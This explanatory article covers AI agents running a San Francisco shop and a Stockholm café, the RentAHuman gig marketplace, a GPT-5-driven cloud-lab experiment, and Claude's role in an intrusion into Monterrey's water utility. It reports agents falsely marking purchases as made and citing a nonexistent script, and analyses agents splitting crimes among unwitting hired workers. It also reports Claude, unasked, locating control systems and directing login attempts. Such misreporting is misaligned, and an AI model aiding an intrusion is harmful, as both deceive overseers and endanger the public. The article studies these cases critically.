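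Luna's position is similar, except that it has cameras and can ask for photographs, though their help is limited. The technology magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Slashdot, reports that Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster in photographs and asked a clerk to remove it. Anyone in the room could have checked by touching it. The same clerk sometimes ignores requests to check something in the back, because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. If he said he had checked, Luna probably couldn't tell whether that was true unless a camera covered the spot.

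Card payments and bank balances are more reliable because machines record them, but they contain very little information about the state of the shop. A payment to a candle vendor doesn't prove that the candles arrived, and a day without sales could mean that customers didn't want anything or that the shop never opened.

The agent's own records can also be wrong. When another Andon agent bought supplies for a Fortune conference, it marked items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. Lichtenberg reports that the goods arrived barely in time. At one of the vending machines, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to use a script that filled Amazon shopping carts. The script didn't exist, but the agent gave its name and a list of inputs when Andon Labs asked about it.

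Even accurate feedback may not reveal a bad decision. Andon also runs a café in Stockholm, whose agent, Mona, started on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than Claude. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. A delivery notice would have recorded the order as a success. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli report, adds that Mona missed the bakery's ordering deadline several times. The baristas bought pastries at a supermarket instead, so customers still had something to eat and the café looked more competent than its agent was.

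### The first five months

Luna scheduled nobody to work on opening day, according to a Business Insider report that RetailWire cites. It also understaffed the busy weekend hours until Andon's team discussed the schedule with it. Later in April, scheduling errors closed the shop for three days. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. By then the shop had lost about $13,000.

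Results from the summer were no better. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* cites a New York Times report that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and had excused 27 late arrivals. In September the SFGATE reporter found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, which would mean a loss of $40,000. The two figures may include different costs.

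Luna estimated that the store would break even at about $500 a day. Rent is $250 a day, and two full-time workers, paid $22 and $24 an hour for 40-hour weeks, add about $263 a day when their wages are spread over seven days. That comes to $513 before the cost of stock. The estimate makes sense only if Luna meant $500 in profit on the goods rather than in sales, or left out some of these costs.

The Stockholm café spent about $38,000 in its first months and took in $9,000. ynet reports that the agent began to cut back its excessive orders after Andon switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Andon did not run a comparison shop, so it is unclear how a human manager would have done with the same rent and budget. An inexperienced human owner could also lose money on a boutique for five months.

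### Who makes the decisions?

Petersson says that Andon's businesses have no human "decision-makers", though they do employ people for physical work. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of Andon investor Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post written by Luna, is more modest, saying that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, but asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. A model's account of its own independence is weak evidence, but visitors and staff mostly agree that Luna handles the routine choices about stock, prices and schedules.

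The dismissal of an employee in August 2026 is a better test, because it was the most serious decision attributed to Luna. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the employee handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a summary of a Time article. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Andon then told it to search its stored notes for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and people at Andon reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

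Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that, according to Andon, humans step in only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Tolerating lateness is neither, but Andon still chose the moment, raised the question and pointed to the rule that would decide it, so calling this Luna's decision overstates Luna's role.

The employees also do some of the managing. One told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. Another told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Employees can refuse or correct the AI's instructions, and at Andon Market they routinely do.

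Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon. The company does have a product to market, since in September it announced Pion, software for handing a business over to agents. But marketing can still produce evidence, and Andon has published plenty that is unflattering. The founders told Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they want to find out what such agents can and can't handle. Petersson told the New York Times that the experiment is a reason not to give AI full control of a business.

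Andon's claim is roughly right by number of decisions, since Luna makes far more than Andon does, but it is wrong about the decisions that everything else depends on. People chose the premises, signed the lease, provided the money, took on the legal duties of an employer and prompted the only dismissal. A model can't sign a lease or employ anyone in its own name, so a person or company has to accept these obligations, and whoever accepts them can also end the arrangement.

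Andon is now measuring part of this support. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a vending business that Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, runs in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office. Andon no longer acts as the supplier, so Beam has to maintain its own inventory and coordinate deliveries. The evaluation records how often and how people intervene. Andon still caps spending, and a human has to approve each bank transfer.

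## RentAHuman: a marketplace where software can hire strangers

Luna could hire shop staff because Andon was ready to become their legal employer. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early February 2026, lets an agent pay strangers by the task, which takes much less preparation. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) names the founders as Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani. Liteplo has said that agents built on Claude wrote the whole site, according to heise online's *Rent a human*.

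### How an agent hires someone

On 13 February an agent posted a request for someone to meet its user, David, at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 and hand him a cold Pepsi. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the listing. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) traces it to an account called Clawdia, which posted it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

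Before an agent can hire anyone through RentAHuman, a person has to open an account and create a key that identifies the agent, and someone has to supply the money. The documentation of Sazabi, a company whose own agent can use the marketplace, lists the account and key as prerequisites and describes a switch that limits the agent to reading.

After that, hiring is a series of tool calls, much like the one that opened the side door. The agent can search for workers by skill, location and hourly rate and message one of them. It can also post a task, which the site calls a bounty, and wait for people to apply. Once the agent or its user picks a worker, a third party holds the fee in escrow. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* lists bank cards and a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar as ways to pay. The worker does the job and sends proof, such as a photograph, and the agent or its user then approves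 the work and releases the money.

David's agent wrote the listing and may also have chosen the drink. A stranger would have had to buy it and walk to the club, and could have chosen not to. The agent could have learned the outcome only from the stranger or David. Neither Krook nor Mehta and Deshkumar report whether David got the Pepsi.

### How much work was there?

The site attracted workers much faster than jobs. Soon after the launch, Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported that the site's own counters showed more than 160,000 people for hire and 81 agents, or about 2,000 people per agent. Many of the jobs were publicity for the idea of software hiring people. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an offer of $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. A few weeks later, Futurism's *Liberation Day* reported that holding signs in public had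 become the site's standard job.

On 20 February the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties". Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded every listing that the public interface returned that day and got 303. The numbers differ because one listing can have places for many workers, such as a request for 500 people to follow a social media account. The places in the 303 listings add up to exactly 12,049. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the homepage figure covers every bounty in the site's history, but say they can't confirm this. The exact match makes it more likely that the figure was the number of places in that day's listings.

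Even 303 overstates how many listings were available, because only 168 were still open. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 0.8% of places had a worker, but their count of 295 filled places would make it 2.4%. The median price was $25 per worker.

It is also unclear how many of the employers were software. About a third of the listings (99) came through MCP or an account key, and the rest through the ordinary web page. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound on automated posting, since a program can also operate a web page. But a person can post with a key, so it isn't a lower bound on posting by AI agents. Some accounts do look automated. One posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another system asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address. Some of the addresses it gave point to whatever computer opens them, so a worker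 who used one would have sent the answer to their own machine.

The second study is larger and more careful. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Removing promotional posts, workers' advertisements for their services and posts that asked nobody to do anything left 779. Two coders independently read each listing and marked which of 13 requirements it contained: 11 kinds of evidence, repeated checks, and physical action. A third coder, who saw both sets of answers, settled the disagreements. The first two coders agreed well, scoring 0.96 for physical action and 0.83 for proof of identity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

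Physical action appeared in 48.5% of the 779 listings, photo proof in 37.1% and identity proof in 30.9%. The site promises to "give your AI a body", but about half the listings didn't involve physical action. Mehta and Deshkumar had earlier found that 91.7% of the February listings allowed remote work. This is consistent with the later 48.5%, because a worker can be anywhere and still have to do something physical, such as photograph a street.

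The results depend on definitions. An earlier round of coding, which YeckehZaare discarded, put location proof at 25.9% rather than the final 10.7% because it confused proof of where a worker had been with physical action. The sample is also not random. Searches for one category of jobs kept failing, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. Above all, the study measures what requesters asked for and can't show that anyone did the work.

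Of the listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 75.0% were requests for physical action, compared with 44.7% of those labelled human. But only 72 listings had an agent or bot label. They were posted under 20 names, and 30 were in one category, research fieldwork. The labels are also unverified. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis for a new study, which seems right.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried the site as a worker. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he offered himself at $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, but got no reply. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He then accepted a job putting up flyers at 50 cents each.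 His contact changed the meeting place while he was in a taxi, and when he arrived the flyers weren't ready. He earned nothing in two days, and every job was advertising for AI start-ups.

### When proof costs more than the work

Even if Rogers had received his flyers, an agent running in a data centre couldn't have seen whether he put them up, so it would have had to pay for evidence. The cheapest evidence is a photograph from the worker, who also has the strongest motive to fake it. A worker could tape up one flyer, photograph it from several angles and throw the rest away, or generate the pictures with an image model.

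If an agent offers a worker $10 to distribute twenty flyers, and doing the job honestly costs him $6 in time and fares, he is left with $4. The agent could hire a second stranger to check his work, but she would have to walk the same route and look for each flyer, so she asks for $12. The check then costs more than the job itself and brings the agent's total to $22.

Checking only some of the jobs is cheaper. If the agent checks a share s of them and pays nothing when it catches a fake, a cheat can expect 10 × (1 − s) dollars. Honesty pays better only if

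10 × (1 − s) < 4, so s > 0.6

The agent has to check more than 60% of jobs, at an average cost of at least $7.20 per job. This assumes that the checker is honest and that rain hasn't taken the flyers down. The checker is as tempted to stay at home as the worker, although two strangers would find it harder to invent matching details.

The calculation changes if a cheat has more to lose than one fee. If getting caught also costs him $20 in future work, because the site closes his account, the condition becomes

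10 × (1 − s) − 20 × s < 4, so s > 0.2

and the cost of checking falls to about $2.40 per job. This works only if he can't return the next day under another name, which may be one reason why so many listings ask for proof of identity. YeckehZaare's coding doesn't separate identity checks that prove the work from those that are a condition of getting it, so the reason is a guess. A shop employee who is due back the next morning already has something to lose.

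Some proof takes almost no extra effort because a machine produces it in the normal course of its work, as the contact in the side door does. An agent that hires strangers would benefit from choosing tasks that leave this kind of record, such as delivering a parcel to a depot that scans it on arrival. For most other tasks, the worker has to help provide the proof. Depending on the listing, this may mean showing their face, using a personal account or remaining available for later checks. YeckehZaare points out that the posted price doesn't reveal these requirements.

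Workers can't verify their employers either. One of the February study's two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Escrow didn't protect the researcher, because the requester got the follow before any booking existed. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is widespread, since 35 of the 37 bounties marked "completed" showed no filled places. That is weak evidence, because a requester who had given up could have closed a listing in the same way.

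### Do hired people give an agent a body?

Krook argues that an agent with a payment card and access to a labour platform can hire people to drive, carry things and deal with others face to face. It can also use their senses, for instance by asking a courier whether some food smells bad. Krook thinks that hired workers already make it possible for AI systems to commit physical crimes, because an agent can divide a plan into parts that each look harmless and give each part to a different person. No worker would then know enough to object. Earlier writers had assumed that AI systems would need advanced robots to commit such crimes.

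Krook is right that hiring people lets an agent act in the physical world without waiting for robotics. But saying that the agent "gains all the physical capabilities" of a human is an overstatement. The worker controls their own actions, while the agent sends messages and waits for replies, roughly like a customer on the telephone. It can't make the worker do the task, and Adi's ten messages did not get the flowers delivered.

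Workers' refusal is still an unreliable safeguard. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a listing that sought people to open online accounts in bulk, a common preparation for fraud, and 87 people applied. The applications don't show that anyone completed the job, but many people were evidently willing to consider it. Dividing a plan into innocent-looking tasks weakens the safeguard further, because workers who don't know about a crime have no reason to refuse to take part.

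Splitting a plan among more workers also makes it more likely to fail. If five strangers each do their part correctly 80% of the time, all five succeed in only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of attempts. The agent can hire replacements, but it has to notice the failure first, which again requires proof that each task was done. Each extra worker can also tell the police what the agent asked for.

Most of the evidence of actual misuse concerns online fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar sort suspicious listings into categories such as account fraud, impersonation, social media manipulation and information gathering. Their category counts add up to 35 listings, though elsewhere they count 51. The largest category, information gathering, has 12 listings, including the calls to the library and a request for photographs of a glacier. They also coded David's Pepsi as relevant to security. The real cases that Krook cites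 involve chatbots that encouraged or advised people, and agents that acted online. No agent in those cases hired people to commit a crime.

Investigators should be able to trace the requester in many cases, because the site has a record of the account, key, messages and payment. Krook adds that courts can order AI companies to preserve chat logs. But workers see very little of this. The site labelled 300 of the 303 February listings as posted by a human, including all 99 that came through MCP or a key, and one account used three names. If a user hides their identity and runs an open model that needs no account, the worker may be the only person investigators can identify. Krook warns that the police would then have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible.

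### Who is legally responsible?

Krook mainly analyses English law, which has long dealt with people who commit crimes through others. In an old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, although his wife had given the child the apple. Lawyers call a person in her position an innocent agent, and a hired worker who knows nothing of the crime has the same protection. A worker who knows the essential facts can be guilty, and choosing to stay ignorant of them may not be a defence.

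If a user tells an agent to organise a crime, the user is liable, however many workers and programs stand in between. Liability is harder to assign when a user asks for something legal, such as making money, and the agent sets up a fraud that the user neither wanted nor foresaw. Krook argues that this user lacks the intent that most serious crimes require. The developer didn't intend the fraud either, and the agent isn't a legal person, so if the workers also didn't know about the fraud, nobody is guilty.

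Krook supports this by counting the outcomes for four parties in each of five scenarios. Of the twenty outcomes, only one is clear liability, ten depend on what the party knew or intended, and nine are no liability. The count exaggerates the problem, because five of the outcomes concern the agent itself, which can't be convicted under current law in any scenario, and because a crime goes unpunished only if all four parties avoid liability in the same scenario.

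To close the remaining gap, Krook proposes strict liability for some harms that agents cause, which would remove the need to prove intent or carelessness. One precedent is the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous liable for the harm it does. Krook concedes that the comparison works badly for an agent that has never misbehaved, because its user had no warning. Krook also expects courts to demand more care from workers as the risks become better known, for instance when an agent asks them to accept a large transfer of money.

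Injury to the worker is a more ordinary and probably more likely problem. Andon took on an employer's duties towards Luna's staff. But a RentAHuman worker who falls off a ladder while hanging a sign may not know whether a person or a program posted the job, or which country the account holder lives in. Financial Express found no mention of insurance or worker protection on the site.

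## GPT-5 in an automated biology laboratory

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds and sells robotic laboratories, published an experiment in which OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures and robots in Boston made and tested them. GPT-5 then used the measurements to design the next set. In an automated laboratory like this, the machines that do the work also measure the result, whereas an agent that hires strangers has to pay extra to find out whether they did the work.

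### A laboratory that takes orders over the internet

Much of the daily work in biology consists of moving small amounts of liquid between containers, keeping it warm and measuring what happens. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) defines a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software, while robots carry out the experiments and return the data.

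Ginkgo builds its laboratory from carts. Each cart holds one instrument, such as a centrifuge or an incubator, and a robot arm that moves samples in and out. A track carries the samples between carts, so the same equipment can run many sequences of steps. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* compares the track to an oversized toy train set. In the GPT-5 experiment, the samples were in plastic plates about the size of an index card, each with 384 small wells.

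In March 2026, Ginkgo launched a web service for the laboratory, which has more than 70 instruments. According to Ginkgo Bioworks (2026), a researcher submits a plan in ordinary language, and software returns a price and an assessment of whether the machines can run the plan. Prices start at $39 a run, as reported in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

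The experiment concerned cell-free protein synthesis. Cells make proteins by following instructions in DNA, and companies usually produce a protein such as insulin by putting the DNA for it into living cells and growing them. In the cell-free method, technicians instead break cells open and keep the liquid inside, called lysate, which still contains the machinery for making proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, energy sources and building blocks, and the mixture produces the protein in a tube or well. The method is quick, but it is expensive at scale and hard to improve because so many ingredients affect one another.

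The protein in this case was an engineered jellyfish protein that glows green, so an instrument can tell from the brightness how much of it a well contains. The goal was to lower the specific cost, which is the cost of the ingredients per gram of protein:

specific cost ($/g) = cost of the mixture ($/L) ÷ yield (g/L)

A new mixture can therefore beat an old one by costing less or by producing more protein.

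### One round of the experiment

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how each round started with plans for plates. In each plan, GPT-5 specified 78 mixtures, with four wells for each so that errors would partly average out. The remaining wells held controls and known amounts of the green protein. GPT-5 planned the first round using only what it had learned in training, without examples or earlier results.

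A program then checked each plan against fixed rules. The ingredients had to be in stock, the machines had to be able to dispense the volumes, and the controls had to be in the right places. The team generated twice as many plans as it needed because some failed. Ginkgo's software turned the plans that passed into instructions for the machines.

Dispensers filled the wells, one of them using sound to move tiny droplets. The plates usually incubated for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Another instrument then measured the glow, and software converted the brightness into grams per litre by comparing it with wells containing known amounts. GPT-5 received the yields as a data file, wrote a notebook entry with its interpretation and next hypotheses, and designed more plates. Scientific American reports that a cycle of analysis and design took about an hour.

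The loop between GPT-5 and the laboratory was closed but slow. In six rounds, the model had only five chances to start a new round with the complete results of an earlier one.

Two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had fundamental design flaws. For one plate, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed volume of one ingredient to make room for others, and the total volume came out too large. This is apparently the plate that an OpenAI researcher described to Scientific American as containing a negative amount of water. Technicians noticed the problem and ran the plate anyway, at a slightly larger volume than specified. For the other plate, GPT-5 wrote code that converted units incorrectly, so every well contained only two sugars and produced no protein.

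Smith and colleagues describe this as an error rate below 1%, but they count only plates that had already passed the check, so the rate applies to GPT-5 and the checking program together. The second error also shows a limit of such programs, which can establish that the robots are able to make a mixture but not that the mixture makes sense.

### What people did

The phrase "minimal human involvement" in Ginkgo Bioworks's (2026) announcement fairly describes how the team chose the mixtures, but humans did most of the rest of the project. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty as saying that humans conceived the scientific direction and objective. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the procedures the machines followed, and GPT-5 could only fill in the mixtures.

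The paper's list of contributions gives some idea of the physical work. It credits eight people with preparing lysate, five with preparing solutions of the other ingredients, eight with loading and unloading the machines, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Some people appear under more than one task.

People also made changes between and during rounds, some of them at GPT-5's suggestion:

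| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Staff adjusted some solutions so that the robots could dispense them more evenly |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 had the first round's results |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 had internet access, a computer, more data and a paper on the best earlier recipe; staff supplied better DNA and lysate |
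| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | The team ranked GPT-5's plans with a scoring guide by human experts |

The adjustment in the first round began when GPT-5 wrote in its notebook that wells with the same mixture gave very different yields, with a standard deviation above 40% of the average. Staff tested by hand how the solutions behaved in the dispenser and changed several of them. The typical standard deviation then fell to 17% of the average.

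Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures across the six rounds, but their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. Their overall totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates apparently include tests outside these rounds. The project took six months, including two for the last three rounds.

### Where the 40% came from

The baseline was a recipe from *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the laboratory of the bioengineer Michael Jewett. The recipe produces 2.39 grams of the green protein per litre at $698 per gram. The best new mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, a 27% higher yield at a 40% lower cost per gram. These are ingredient costs, which are far below the price of ready-made kits.

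The new figures imply that a litre of the mixture costs about $1,283 (422 × 3.04), compared with $1,676 for the older recipe. The mixture became 23% cheaper and produced 27% more, and the two changes contributed about equally to the lower specific cost.

Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the older recipe's cost. The new mixture contains a sixth less lysate and about 40% less DNA, which accounts for roughly $330 of the $393 saved per litre. Smith and colleagues used the same amounts of both in every mixture unless they noted otherwise, so this part of the saving apparently came from the people who designed the procedure, not from GPT-5. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients, and its contribution should show mainly in the yield, which rose despite the reduced lysate and DNA.

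But the yield also depended on what people supplied. The largest jump came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 received its new tools and the Olsen paper at the same time as the laboratory switched to better DNA and lysate. The results don't show how much each change contributed. The baseline figures come from Olsen and colleagues, not from a test of their recipe with Ginkgo's improved materials, so the comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from a better recipe and how much from better lysate.

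Jewett told the journal Nature that the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own, according to Buntz. However, GPT-5 had proposed replacing one expensive group of ingredients with cheaper precursors before it had access to the Olsen paper, in which the same replacement is central, evidently using some relevant knowledge of chemistry. The project tested about 29 times as many mixtures as the 1,231 in the earlier study, so some of the improvement may reflect the number of attempts. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary optimisation program on the same robots, which would have helped to show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

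The record came from tubes that staff prepared by hand. These reactions yield more in tubes than in small wells, probably because more oxygen reaches the liquid. In the 384-well plates, the record mixture produced only 0.29 grams per litre, slightly more than the estimated 0.25 for the older recipe. Another of GPT-5's mixtures averaged 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, though results varied widely between repeats, and it cost only $8 more per gram than the winner in tubes. The second mixture may therefore be more useful to a laboratory that works mainly with plates.

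OpenAI states that the results cover one protein and one cell-free system, that oxygen and container shape can strongly affect yields, and that people had to improve procedures and handle ingredients. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test showed clear production of only six.

All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when NPR reported on it in June 2026. Ginkgo now sells both the improved mixture and the kind of equipment used in the experiment. *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (Buntz, 2026) calls the paper a commercial proof of concept as well as a scientific result. The cost reduction is probably real, but the 40% figure includes the contributions of staff and new materials, so it doesn't isolate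 the effect of GPT-5.

### Why the laboratory suited a hosted model

GPT-5 interacted with the laboratory only through data, but this hardly limited it because Ginkgo had already standardised the physical work. Every plate needed the same few operations, so GPT-5 could fully specify a new experiment by listing ingredients and volumes. Ginkgo's dispensers carried out instructions automatically, whereas the employees at Andon Market could ignore them. Ginkgo's technicians could still stop a plate.

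GPT-5 also received unusually good feedback. It was given the yield of every mixture, a number directly relevant to its goal, whereas Luna often had only photographs and staff reports.

Delay was not a problem either, because if a reaction takes 20 hours, an hour of analysis adds only 5% to the cycle. Each well held a fiftieth of a millilitre, which contains about three cents' worth of ingredients at the prices above, so GPT-5 could afford thousands of bad guesses, far more than a shop could.

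The A-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, which uses robots and AI to make new materials, also depends on these conditions. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that work stops when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student may have to wake up, log in and try to fix it. Early on, the team attached a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

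In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in Nature that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. They later had to correct the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims. Measuring how brightly a protein glows is much easier than establishing that a material is new, and running more experiments doesn't help if the measurement can't settle the question.

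### Novices with a language model

At Ginkgo, robots and experienced staff did the physical work. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told NPR that he worries about people with little or no scientific training using AI to run experiments with questionable goals. A language model can advise such people, but they or someone else must still do the physical work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much that advice helps. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

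Participants worked on five tasks that together represent the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless and the tasks were separate, so nobody assembled a dangerous virus. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff gave no technical help, and the people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

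The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants who could use language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference means little, since two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without, but there were so few successes that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated effect was that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could plausibly reduce the chance of success moderately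 or more than double it. Because this analysis was added after the trial, it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the language-model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants with language models also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish.

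### Is manual skill the obstacle?

Some of the evidence suggests that GPT-5 succeeded at Ginkgo because robots carried out its instructions accurately, while the novices failed because good advice couldn't make up for their lack of practice. Laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as how healthy cells look or how to avoid contaminating them. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach such skills better than reading text does.

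Other results make manual skill a less likely explanation. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants did much worse at joining DNA, for which the language models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Manual skill would not have corrected that advice, but an expert might have noticed the mistakes before starting. At Ginkgo, a program rejected some of the bad plans.

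The two studies can't settle the matter because they differ in so many ways. GPT-5 adjusted a mixture within one fixed procedure, and experts chose the goal and prepared the materials. The novices had to learn several procedures from scratch. Ginkgo's team could discard thousands of poor mixtures and keep the best, while a novice had eight weeks to make a few attempts work. The trial, unlike the Ginkgo experiment, had a comparison group that worked without language models.

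A direct test would use the same task throughout and separately vary whether a language model is available and whether robots or novices do the physical work. If the model helped much more when robots did the work, manual skill would be a likely explanation. A similar benefit with robots and novices would suggest that the quality of the advice matters more.

The age of the models is another reason for caution, because most of the trial used models from the first half of 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, partly because models and users will improve and future tools may connect models to automated laboratories.

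Cloud laboratories already offer part of that connection. A novice who rents one doesn't need manual laboratory skills, but still has to specify a sensible experiment and recognise a wrong result. The laboratory's staff have to obtain the materials and load the machines, so they can ask what the experiment is for and refuse to run it.

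## An attempt to reach a water utility's control systems

Paying customers can send orders to Ginkgo's robots. A water utility's pumps and valves also respond to commands sent over a network, but only the utility's staff are supposed to send them. In January 2026, an intruder in the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude to explore that network. Claude identified a server that linked the offices to the control systems, but the attempts to log in to it failed.

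### Office computers and control systems

A water utility has an office network, or information technology (IT), that handles email, bills and customer records, and an operational technology (OT) network that runs the plant.

A water utility may use a pump to fill a storage tank on a hill. A sensor measures the water level and sends it to a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer in a cabinet near the pump. The controller starts the pump when the level falls below one limit and stops it at another. This closed loop works without the utility's offices, the internet or any AI. In a control room, an operator watches the level on a screen and can change the limits or stop the pump. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software collects readings from many sites and passes on the operator's commands.

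Office staff also need some of these readings, for instance to plan maintenance, so a gateway passes data between the two networks. Firewalls should block most other traffic. An intruder who steals billing records harms customers' privacy without interrupting their water supply, but one who reaches the controllers may be able to stop the pump, partly because many industrial devices hardly check who is sending a command.

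Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes similar equipment in a power generation system built for a NATO exercise. The system has nearly 70 physical devices, and participants can watch turbines slow and circuit breakers open as a result of what they do on their computers. Because the actuators in such a plant are already installed, software with access to a controller could move thousands of litres of water without a robot or a helper.

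Some safety devices work without the network. A relief valve has a spring that gives way when the pressure gets too high, and no command can change how stiff the spring is. A float in a tank can cut a pump's power directly. Other safety functions run on controllers, which an intruder might reach. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), a US government warning, lists safety controllers among the models that attackers are targeting.

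### The intrusion in Monterrey

The utility, Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey, serves about five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). It was one target in a campaign against Mexican public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, uncovered the campaign when it recovered a large collection of the attacker's material. It asked Dragos, an American industrial security company, to examine the material about the utility.

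Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the events from more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Once inside the office network, the attacker told Claude to gather information about it. Although nobody had asked it to look for control systems, Claude found a server with a gateway and a management platform for industrial equipment, recognised what they were for, and rated the server as a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and prepared attempts to log in.

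SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, which draws on Dragos's full report, says that Claude directed two rounds of automated login attempts. Both failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker entered any control system or could see what the plant was doing.

OpenAI's GPT models had a smaller part, processing the stolen data and writing it up in Spanish. Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program that it revised as parts of it failed. Writing, testing and correcting worked well on the office network because its computers returned an error or a result at once, whereas the gateway returned only a refusal.

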